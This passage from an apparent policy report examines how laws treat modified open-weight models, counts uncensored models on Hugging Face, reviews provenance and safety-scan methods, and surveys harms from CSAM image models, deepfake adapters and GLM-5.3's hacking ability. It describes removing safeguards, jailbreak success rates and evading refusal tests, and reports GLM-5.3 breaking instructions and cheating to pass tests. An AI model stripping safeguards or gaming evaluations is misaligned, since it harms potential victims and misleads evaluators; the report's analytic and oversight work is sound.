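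On its own, a cumulative count like this could cover hobbyists. If training a base model took 10^26 operations, anyone who fine-tunes it for an evening produces a model with a slightly higher total. SB 53 avoids this problem because its definition of a frontier developer requires having used, or intending to use, that much computing to train the model. On the most natural reading, the original developer's computing doesn't count toward the modifier's total. Someone who adds 4 × 10^18 operations to another company's 10^26 model has contributed less than a ten-millionth of the required amount.

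SB 53 also reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers still have to report critical safety incidents, so the definition of "frontier developer" matters even for companies below that revenue threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and has the same revenue floor for its duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. Its main addition is an annual independent audit from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) also describes as a duty of large frontier developers. With these limits, counting compute cumulatively would put little burden on a hobbyist, but the laws also place no such duties on the maker of an uncensored model.

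The EU's April 2025 draft shows what can happen without such limits. Under one of its proposals, as the Future of Life Institute describes it, a modifier would have become the provider of a systemic-risk model once the original training and the modification together passed 10^25 operations. A weekend of fine-tuning could have brought full systemic-risk duties if the base model was just below the threshold, but none if the base model was much smaller. The final criterion for modifiers compares only the compute used for the modification with the compute used for the original training.

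The 10^26 threshold is starting to miss original models as well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. A company can still qualify as a frontier developer through one larger model, but a threshold that leaves out some of the most capable models cannot reliably identify which derivatives matter.

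### Closing the gaps in the count

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds and close the loopholes in them. They were writing about the EU Act and US Executive Order 14110, which set a 10^26 threshold before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Their main worry about fine-tuning is that a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then continue training it on a large amount of general-purpose data. Neither stage alone would exceed the threshold, but the finished model may be as capable as one that did.

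One proposal would count fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. This figure is based on an estimate that fine-tuning produces a statistically significant improvement, of about 2%, when it uses 14.4% of the original compute. If a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25, the fine-tuning would use 22% of the original compute. It would therefore count, bringing the total to 1.1 × 10^26, and the developer would have to report the model.

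This would work against a company trying to avoid a threshold, but it would catch almost no cheap modifications, because 15% of the example model's training compute is still 225,000 times what the company used. The table compares the cost of reaching each threshold for that model, using the same assumptions about speed and price.

| Job or legal line | Operations | Further training on a 70-billion-weight model | Approximate cost |
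|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning in the example | 4.2 × 10^18 | 10 million tokens | $8 |
| EU draft of April 2025 | 3.3 × 10^21 | 8 billion tokens | $6,000 |
| EU fallback, ordinary model | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion tokens | $62,000 |
| 15% rule (Pistillo and Villalobos) | 9.5 × 10^23 | 2.25 trillion tokens | $1.8 million |
| EU one-third rule | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion tokens | $3.9 million |
| SB 1047, for base models above 10^26 only | 3 × 10^25 | 71 trillion tokens | $56 million |

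Their other corrections have similar limits. They suggest that regulators assume developers use up to ten times less compute when they reuse an existing model, for instance by distillation, and 20–76% less when they enlarge one. A tenfold adjustment could matter for a student model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, which would then count as 2 × 10^25, but it would make no difference to an adapter trained with 10^18.

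Pistillo and Villalobos would also count the compute a model uses when answering, because a model given more time to work on a problem can match one with more training. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer can replace roughly 100 times more training. This is hard to turn into a rule for open-weight models, because users decide how long a downloaded model may work on a problem, and the developer would have to guess how much compute they will use before releasing it.

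### Judging the change by its effects

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a test that combines a compute threshold with consequence scanning, a structured exercise in which an organisation works through the possible effects of a product. The test is meant to identify whether a modification introduces a new risk or amplifies an existing one. They argue that duties should grow with the extent of the change and with the severity and likelihood of harm.

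Their hybrid test fits the problem better than a pure compute count. In one of their examples, fine-tuning a model on a car insurer's past decisions might take little computing but teach it to discriminate against certain customers. Removing refusals also plainly amplifies a risk. But a hybrid test can catch cheap modifications only if added risk is enough on its own. If the modifier must also exceed a compute threshold, the test would still miss the $2.50 removal of safeguards.

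If risk alone is enough to trigger the duties, every modifier has to do at least a brief scan to find out whether they apply. That seems reasonable for a company preparing a commercial product, and Hacker and Holweg suggest simpler compliance options for small firms. Requiring a scan is less promising for uncensored models, whose makers regard refusals as a defect. A regulator would need to be able to check the scan or run its own.

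A more direct option is to measure how far the modified model's behaviour has moved from the original's. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. One method compares how well the two models do at different kinds of task. Another compares their answers question by question. Both need extensive testing, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies that are easier to measure, such as the amount of data or computing used in the modification. Researchers would first have to check these proxies against real changes in behaviour.

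Capability tests can miss the removal of safeguards, because a model without refusals may have almost the same capability profile as the original. Comparing individual answers would reveal the difference, but only if the questions include harmful requests. A regulator who tested only for quality would have passed several of the compressed copies in which Kadadekar found weakened refusals.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one, so where to set the cut-off is a matter of law and policy. They do not set one themselves. They also doubt that developers will soon be able to predict how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour. A rule based on behaviour would therefore depend on testing models after they have been modified, and the tests could easily cost more than the modifications.

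### Triggers based on revenue, reach or capability

A revenue threshold works well in SB 53 as a limit on who bears the heaviest duties, because it is easy to check and protects small firms. But it has little value for finding dangerous modifications, since an anonymous account that gives away an uncensored model has no revenue.

CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the Joint Research Centre, which proposes treating the number of people who use a model as a sign of systemic risk. This measure could catch a derivative that became the default in a popular application, as the Venice model did on Venice's own site. It would be harder to apply to downloaded models, because people can run them on their laptops without reporting it to anyone, and repackaged copies split a model's users among many uploads.

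Capability is closer than training compute to what legislators care about, and the EU already uses it in part. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 operations. But the model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A model that can help with a cyberattack today will still be able to do so in three years, when it may be far behind the most advanced models and its uncensored copies will run on cheaper hardware.

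A fixed capability trigger would avoid this. A regulator could list specific dangerous abilities, test each major base model for them once, and apply the result to its derivatives regardless of how little compute the modifications took. Removing only a model's refusals leaves its abilities largely intact, so the original test would usually still be a fair guide to uncensored models. It would be unreliable where further training had greatly improved a dangerous skill, as it did with hacking in GLM-5.3.

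## What do the model hubs show, and can a derivative be traced to its source?

A regulator could test a base model once and apply the result to its derivatives only if it knew which models those were. Counts from Hugging Face suggest that uncensored models make up about 0.5% of the site's uploads, and that most of them are compressed copies. Researchers who have the files can usually tell whether a derivative came from a particular base model, even when the uploader does not say so, but this does not tell them who made the derivative.

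### Counting uncensored models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It used 55 keywords, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific accounts. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as irrelevant. The rest were 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merges and 178 datasets. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's decisions by hand or measure its error rate.

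At least 1,055 accounts had published an original uncensored model, and 61% of them had published only one. Compression is far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. The largest, mradermacher, made 2,905. The third largest made 364, out of a collection of more than 26,000 converted models of all kinds. Redistributors also copy some originals more than others. They made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or more than nine per model, compared with an average of 2.4.

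Accounts published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the free removal tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterward. The tool accounts for much of this increase but probably not all of it. It produced 54% of new originals in early 2026, but roughly 150 a month were still made in other ways, well above the earlier average. Hugging Face as a whole was also growing quickly.

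10a Labs traced 57% of the uncensored models to base models from Western developers, chiefly Meta, and 38% to base models from Chinese developers, chiefly Alibaba. The share of new uploads built on Chinese models was 1% in early 2024 and has been between 43% and 55% since the second quarter of 2025. Rules that applied only to American and European base developers would therefore miss close to half of new uploads.

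### Applications built on them

On GitHub, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It classed the rest, including tools for processing documents, as ambiguous, and had no category for harmless applications.

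*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, reached a much lower figure. It found 229 such applications on GitHub, and two security professionals reviewed them by hand. They judged most to be benign and 14, or 6%, to be malicious. All 14 were for role play or storytelling with sexual or otherwise offensive content, including a chatbot that imitates Hitler. The two studies searched at different times and with different terms, but the gap suggests that the 25% figure depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as malicious.

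New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Most of that growth came before the removal tool existed. 10a Labs links the growth to Ollama, which was making uncensored models easier to install at the time. The evidence is mainly the timing, though 43% of the applications mention Ollama in their instructions. If that explanation is right, being able to run existing uncensored models easily matters more to application builders than the supply of new ones.

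### Why two counts of uncensored models differ

Lin and colleagues counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face as of July 2025. 10a Labs later found 3,471 originals, less than a third as many. Most of the difference disappears when both totals include compressed copies and merges.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2024 to March 2026 | March 2022 to July 2025 |
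| What counts as uncensored | Someone deliberately removed the safeguards | The model lacks proper safeguards |
| Originals | 3,471 | 2,168 |
| Merges | 547 | 744 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 | 8,647 |
| All models | 12,182 | 11,598 |

The second column does not add up exactly, because Lin and colleagues could not determine how some models were made and seem to have put others in two categories. The totals are similar partly by coincidence, because 10a Labs left out everything from 2022 and 2023, and Lin and colleagues finished before the surge of late 2025.

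The methods differ too. Many uploaders describe their models poorly, so Lin and colleagues built a network of 17,104 models and 1,309 datasets, with links showing which had been made from which. They labelled some of these as censored or uncensored, and trained a program to infer the labels of the rest from their descriptions and neighbours in the network. For example, if a model has no useful description but its maker trained it on a dataset of harmful answers, the program can infer that the model is probably uncensored.

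On models with known labels, the program was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 74% for a keyword search and 85% for a Llama model that read the descriptions. The Llama result is a reason for some caution about 10a Labs' count, which also relied on a language model, though GPT-5 is considerably more capable. The 98.9% may overstate the program's accuracy, since many of the known labels came from the uploaders' own tags.

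Lin and colleagues also tested 84 of the models they had identified as uncensored. These answered 69% of harmful requests on average, compared with 23% for 22 censored models. Many "uncensored" models therefore still refuse fairly often.

The definition of an uncensored model matters most for the best-known models. Lin and colleagues include Mistral-7B-v0.1 and GPT-J-6B, which their developers released without safeguards. The definition used here excludes them because it requires that someone deliberately removed safeguards. They still show that a rule aimed only at modifiers would miss some models that answer harmful requests from the day of release.

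### A small share of a large site

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected records of 2,942,466 public models for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. The 12,182 models in 10a Labs' count would be 0.4% of these. The best available total for mid-2025 is 1.86 million models, from *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025). Lin and colleagues' 11,598 models would be 0.6% of that total.

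Both percentages are rough. The totals include models for images, speech and other tasks, so the share among text models must be higher. Keyword searches also miss uncensored models that their makers describe in neutral terms. But even if the true number were several times larger, uncensored models would still be a small minority of uploads.

Ordinary derivatives are common. Laufer and colleagues drew family trees of models, including one for IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these came directly from IBM's model, 13 as compressed copies and five as fine-tunes. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, had derivatives of their own. A developer that monitored only its model's direct derivatives would have seen about an eighth of this family.

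Derivatives also account for a growing share of downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) uses Hugging Face's internal records to study 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models. Among the most popular models, compressed ones rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. In 2025, adapters and similar lightweight fine-tunes made up another 8.8%, and merges 1.3%.

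Three organisations that mainly repackage other people's models received over 22% of downloads of recently created models. One of them, mlx-community, has about 4,000 members, converts models for Apple computers, and made 218 of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' count. Much of the work of spreading uncensored models is therefore a by-product of a service that ordinary users rely on.

### What download counts leave out

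Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads for each model they call uncensored, which implies about 179 million in total. But seven original releases from Mistral AI and the research group EleutherAI account for roughly 40% of those downloads. The most downloaded, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has almost 20 million. The total is therefore a poor measure of demand for models with their safeguards removed.

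Many downloads happen automatically, without a person choosing the model. Longpre and colleagues cite vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automatic tests repeatedly download a small, old model that hardly anyone uses. To reduce such distortions, they count at most one download per user per day and, for most comparisons, ignore models more than a year old. They still call the result only a proxy for use.

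A single download might come from someone who never opens the file or from a company that uses it to serve thousands of customers. Hugging Face's figures also omit copies that people get from Ollama or share privately. Longpre and colleagues' data exclude models that were no longer on the site by the time of the study, so an account that Hugging Face had already removed would not appear in the download history.

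Counting models on Hugging Face alone also misses copies on other sites. Lin and colleagues looked for their 11,598 models on five other sites and found 3,826 of them, or 33%, mostly on the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope. They searched for the same account and model names, so they would have missed any renamed copies. On Hugging Face, only 16.5% of the models carried the "Not-For-All-Audiences" label, which the researchers treat as a sign that the site had identified them as breaking its content policy.

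### What uploaders declare

The simplest way to trace a derivative is to check which base model its uploader named. Hugging Face stores this as a tag, and Laufer and colleagues built their family trees by following the tags from one model to the next.

These tags work well when uploaders are cooperative and careful. 10a Labs failed to determine the base model's origin for only 6.3% of the entries in its collection, mostly copies of models with invented names, but that figure covers only models it found by their descriptions. Lin and colleagues warn that some makers of uncensored models may hide or falsify this information. A missing tag can also prevent every later derivative from being traced to its source.

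Some researchers want to replace scattered descriptions with a standard record called an AI bill of materials. It would state a model's origin, licence, training data and known risks in fixed fields that software can read and check. Erfan and colleagues used an existing tool to generate such records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each.

The average record scored 54 out of 100 for completeness, and the best scored 69. About 73% gave a licence, 39% named a dataset, and 10% contained any assessment of safety risks. Nearly all had something in the description field, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were meaningful, and the rest were placeholders.

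Several fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every record. This suggests that the tool misses some information that uploaders do provide, so they may not be to blame for every gap. A high score is also weak evidence of whether someone has altered the model, since many of the top-scoring records are for compressed or republished copies. A more complete record would help an honest company check what it is using, but it would still depend on what the uploader chose to disclose.

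### Comparing the weights

A model's weights are harder to disguise than its label. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models share an origin. Training starts from random numbers, which differ between developers who start separately. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights but leaves much of their original arrangement in place.

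The test works because the processing units within a layer have no natural order. If unit 57 in one model responds to legal language, the most similar unit in a derivative will usually still be unit 57, but in a separately trained model it could be anywhere in the layer.

The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then checks whether the pairs are in matching positions. It then calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement if the models were unrelated. The developer of the first model can rely on the p-value without trusting whoever supplied the second.

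Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 models with the same design as Llama 2, or 210 possible pairs, and it correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, which is 37.5% of Llama 2's original training and above the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, was derived from Llama 2 70B.

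Cheap modifications should be the easiest to trace by comparing weights, because they usually change the weights least. Compute thresholds miss the same modifications because making them takes little compute. A regulator could use a weight comparison to link an unlabelled uncensored model to a base model whose capabilities it had already tested.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by rearranging the model's units, which doesn't change its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version that first works out which units in the two models correspond. It works on models of different designs, and it still detected the relationship after the researchers had retrained entire layers from scratch. It can also show which layers Meta reused from Llama 3.1 8B in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Its result behaves like a p-value in experiments, but there is no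 mathematical guarantee that it always will, which could matter if someone challenged it in court.

Both versions need the weights of both models and show only that the two are related. Two fine-tunes of the same base would test positive even if neither came from the other, so an investigator would need dates or other evidence to establish which came first. A distilled model would count as unrelated to its teacher, because its weights started from different random numbers.

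### When only the answers are available

A company that runs a derivative behind a website does not have to show anyone the weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a test that works without them. It checks whether the suspected derivative's answers match the possible parent's answers to the same prompts more often than unrelated models' answers do. The test needs a fairly small number of prompts, but it relies on fine-tuning having left most of the parent's behaviour intact.

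Another method uses the order in which a developer's model was trained on its documents. Models tend to memorize later documents better, and a derivative inherits this pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes tests based on this order, which can also link a piece of text to the model that generated it. The tests require either a lot of text or the retraining of several models. For an outsider to check the result, the developer also has to reveal part of its training order, which many developers are reluctant to do because of copyright claims and competition. The paper suggests disclosing only a harmless part, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles.

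Investigators often use simpler clues. Lin and colleagues examined the settings pages, network traffic and user discussions of 188 websites that appeared to offer uncensored AI services, and identified the underlying models for 65 of them. One service had renamed two Dolphin models, which the researchers identified from its users' chat forum.

### Detecting altered safety training

A model's ancestry does not show whether someone has removed its safeguards. A tester can send the model harmful requests and see whether it refuses, but this takes time, and a maker could train a model to refuse the standard test questions and answer others. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that examines the model's internal activations instead.

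The scanner gives the model pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, such as how to build an explosive device and how to build a birdhouse. It records the model's internal activity for each and measures how far apart the two groups are. In a model with safety training, the groups are usually at least four standard deviations apart. The scanner passes a model if the gap is above 3.5 and reports a serious problem if it is below 2. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds on one GPU.

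Messenger, who works at Google Cloud, tested the scanner on 14 models with between one and nine billion weights. He recalculated the thresholds for each model from the other 13, so that the model being tested did not influence them. The scanner put 10 of the 14 models (71%) in the expected category.

Two of the four errors were fairly harmless. In one, the scanner rated an uncensored model as worse than expected. In the other, it reported a serious problem with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official release that did comply with 95% of harmful requests. That warning was useful to anyone planning to use the model, but it also means the scanner cannot distinguish safeguards that were removed from ones that were never there.

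The other two errors were uncensored models that passed the scan and then complied with 97% and 100% of harmful requests. Messenger's second test, which compares a model's internal patterns with those of a clean original, caught one of them. This test requires first tracing the model to its original. Neither test detected the other model, whose internal patterns were almost unchanged.

The measurements are also imprecise. Messenger repeated the calculation with different selections of the same request pairs, and in 26 of 42 cases the plausible range included the pass mark. The 71% comes from only 14 models and could easily be quite different in a larger sample.

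Because uncensored models are so rare, false alarms would be a bigger obstacle to wider use than cost. At 40 seconds each, scanning all 97,940 models in Erfan and colleagues' sample would take about 1,100 GPU-hours, or $3,600 at the rental price used earlier, plus the time to download and load them. But if 500 of every 100,000 models were uncensored, a scanner that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms, about ten for each real case. A host could use such a scanner to choose models for closer testing, but would often be wrong if it acted on the scan alone.

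### From a file to a person

All these methods trace a model to another model. A weight comparison can show that a file came from Llama 2, but not who changed it. Knowing the base model is enough to apply its test results or check its licence. Enforcing a rule that made modifiers liable would also require knowing who the modifier is and how to reach them.

Each "producer" in these counts is an account. One person can run several accounts, and several people can share one, as mradermacher says its team does. 10a Labs did not try to identify anyone. Some modifiers are easy to find because they sell a service under their own name, as Venice does. To identify a hobbyist who uses a pseudonym, an investigator would probably need the host's account records, which would help only if the hobbyist had given accurate details.

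The work involved also depends on whom a rule targets. Twenty-two accounts published 31% of the original uncensored models, so identifying a few people could cover a substantial share. But 61% of producers, more than 640 accounts, published only one model, and each account would need a separate investigation. Redistributors are fewer and more prominent, though many did not remove any safeguards themselves.

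## What harm has been traced to modified models?

The strongest evidence of harm concerns images. Offenders have trained image models on pictures of abused children, and hobbyists have published tens of thousands of adapters that depict real people, nearly all of them women. Criminals also use uncensored text models, but researchers know more about the services on offer than about the victims. The evidence on cyberattacks comes mainly from laboratory tests. As of early October 2026, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, the Z.AI model whose hacking ability has caused much concern.

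### Models trained on abused children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to remove it. In December 2025 its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Some produced accurate likenesses of children whom the analysts knew as victims of abuse. Others depicted child actors, influencers and young sports stars, or specific sexual acts.

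A model that someone has trained to reproduce a particular child is by definition a modified model, and it harms that child because anyone with the file can keep making new abuse images. This harm can be linked to a modified model without tracing an image back to the model that made it. The IWF blames adapters for the rapid spread of AI abuse imagery because they have reduced the skill, time and money an offender needs.

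IWF's overall totals are less useful here because they cover imagery from any generative AI system, open or closed. In 2025, its analysts assessed 8,029 AI images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Girls were the targets in 97% of the illegal AI images. Of the 3,443 videos, 65% were in the most extreme legal category, compared with 43% of criminal videos made without AI. The videos often include real, recognisable victims, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026).

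The trend is also hard to interpret. Analysts recorded only 13 AI videos in 2024. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, but that the count also depends on where analysts look and what the public reports. The total number of images and videos rose by only 14%, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If that total includes all the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third. Offenders may have switched to video, or analysts may have searched in different places.

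### Adapters that depict real adults

Models of adults are much easier to find. For *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. By December 2024 the site had 34,439 of these models, and people had downloaded them 14,908,183 times since it opened in November 2022. About 80% were adapters, and most were named after the person they depicted.

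Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two a mixed group. Film and television actors were the most common subjects, followed by musicians, performers in pornography and internet personalities. Hawkins and colleagues also hand-labelled a separate sample of models from Civitai and Hugging Face, all variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image models. They found 2,083 models of identifiable people, 96% of which depicted women.

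Some of the people these models depict are barely public figures. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Many makers reported training a model on as few as 20 pictures. One video tutorial advertised that training could take as little as 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a high-end home computer can have.

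The number of new models rose sharply in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 a month by December. That month, 44% of the Flux adapters on Civitai depicted identifiable people. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the increase to Flux's better images and the low cost of adapting it. If they are right, Black Forest Labs increased the supply of deepfake models by releasing Flux, even though other people made them.

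One account uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 accounts uploaded only one each. Money seems to have been a weak motive, since users tipped the makers only about $1,500 in total.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so their study shows how available the models were but not what people did with them. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and 0.2% had the tag "nude". These figures probably understate sexual use, because Civitai banned sexual depictions of real people, which gave makers a reason to avoid such tags. None of the model descriptions the researchers examined mentioned the subject's consent.

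Sexual deepfakes also affect people who are not famous. Hawkins and colleagues cite surveys in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake and 15% of American high school students had heard of one depicting someone associated with their school. The victims and the supply of models are well documented, but the link between a particular victim and a particular model usually isn't, because victims generally cannot tell whether the maker used an adapter from Civitai, a "nudify" app or ordinary editing software.

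### Criminal services built on text models

Lin and colleagues examined 188 AI websites and confirmed that 52 ran on uncensored text models. These sites offered sexual role play and storytelling, unrestricted chat, and help with hacking and malicious code. One of them, Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

Sexual role play between an adult and a chatbot is legal in many places, though Lin and colleagues also found services that produced sexual material about children. Their count of 52 websites includes some running models that never had safeguards, so not all of the sites are evidence against people who modify models.

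Criminal intent is clearer on underground forums. Lin and colleagues studied three forums and found 32 listings related to uncensored models, mainly for sexual role play, malicious code and hacking. Experienced members taught newcomers to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two paid chatbots for criminals, and shared scripts for doing so. GitHub also has openly malicious applications that use uncensored models, although 10a Labs and Lin's team report widely different counts.

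But a malicious service does not need a modified model. Criminals also buy jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a paid AI service, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. A seller can use these to pass customers' requests to a commercial model and present the answers as coming from a special criminal one. A service's name is therefore poor evidence of which model it runs on. Even among the websites in Lin and colleagues' study, only 173 of the 543 underlying models identified were confirmed as uncensored.

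One of the better-documented hacking cases involved closed models. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes a hacker who used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in partly automated attacks that broke into at least 14 companies. The security group OALABS Research reconstructed the attacks after receiving a copy of the hacker's working files, which he had left on a compromised computer.

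The evidence on uncensored text models is weaker, because a website or forum listing shows what someone offered but not who lost money or data as a result. Lin and colleagues also studied only sexual role play, sexual storytelling, hacking and malicious code. Their work therefore cannot show whether anyone has used an uncensored model to prepare a chemical attack, the danger Chan and colleagues worried about in 2023.

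### What GLM-5.3 can do in the laboratory

The most detailed tests of an open-weight model's hacking ability come from Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

In one test, GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview each made 410 attempts to write a complete exploit, or working attack, for known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. According to a summary in *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times (12%) and Mythos Preview 56 times (14%). The difference is small enough to be due to chance. In another test, the models had to take full control of open-source programs. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% of the 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and an earlier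 Claude model, Opus 4.6, failed them all.

An Anthropic researcher also had GLM-5.3 examine a popular browser for a day, which took less than an hour of the researcher's own time. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic ran all of these tests in isolated environments, so no real user was attacked.

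Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. That is nearly 500 times what *Badllama 3* reports for the much smaller Llama 3 70B, but many criminal groups could afford it. Removing refusals leaves most of a model's abilities intact, so an uncensored GLM-5.3 would probably write exploits about as well as the original.

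Anthropic competes with Z.AI, and its results support its own decision to restrict Mythos Preview. It also chose the attacks on the safeguards and used its own products for comparison. But *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), a study published by Epoch AI, provides other evidence of GLM-5.3's abilities. It tested the model on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish fixes in the browser's public code before users receive the update, which gives attackers time to work out what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and would have required only one click from the victim.

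Z.AI also gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 when it announced the model in August, Axios reported. The restriction suggests that the company thought the model could cause harm.

Test scores can still mislead, because a tester who checks only the final answers could mistake cheating for hacking skill. The security company Irregular saw GLM-5.3 succeed at multi-stage attacks, but in separate tests the model broke its instructions and cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

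### How soon open models catch up

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that security teams with access to the best closed models have four to seven months to look for flaws before attackers have an open model of similar ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests comparing two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

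AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst might solve to ones that need a security expert with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months earlier.

The seven-month figure comes from a longer test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks to test models on.

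The gap seems to be narrowing, since AISI had measured six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) also supports the lower end of the new range, having found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

AISI warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match the large improvements seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026. Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. This is only one comparison, but it gives no sign that the gap between open and closed models has widened.

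These results don't show how a defended network would fare, because AISI's simulated networks have no security staff trying to stop the attack and no penalty for triggering an alarm. GLM-5.2 also stalled well before the end of the 32 steps. But AISI did not try to tune the open models for the tests, so a skilled attacker might get more out of them.

AISI tested the models as their developers released them and found that the safeguards hardly interfered. CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits. Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get around its refusals. An attacker may therefore not need an uncensored derivative, and a rule aimed only at modifiers would not affect someone who misuses the original model.

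### Few real attacks so far

There is much less evidence from actual attacks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, found on October 6, 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the web-hosting company Donweb's blog. But a month is a short time, since an attacker may need weeks to prepare and a victim may take longer to notice.

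Attackers may also lack the skill to make full use of these models. Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios in June, before the release of GLM-5.3, that much of the AI-generated malware found in real attacks was not very good, and that few criminals knew how to greatly expand their operations with AI. Lawfare reports that open-weight models already help experts find flaws and work faster, but cannot run an entire campaign on request.

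### Why it is hard to identify the model

Investigators might never find out that an attacker used a modified model. The company that runs a closed model receives its users' requests, but no company does when someone runs a model on their own computer. The user can also delete any record they keep.

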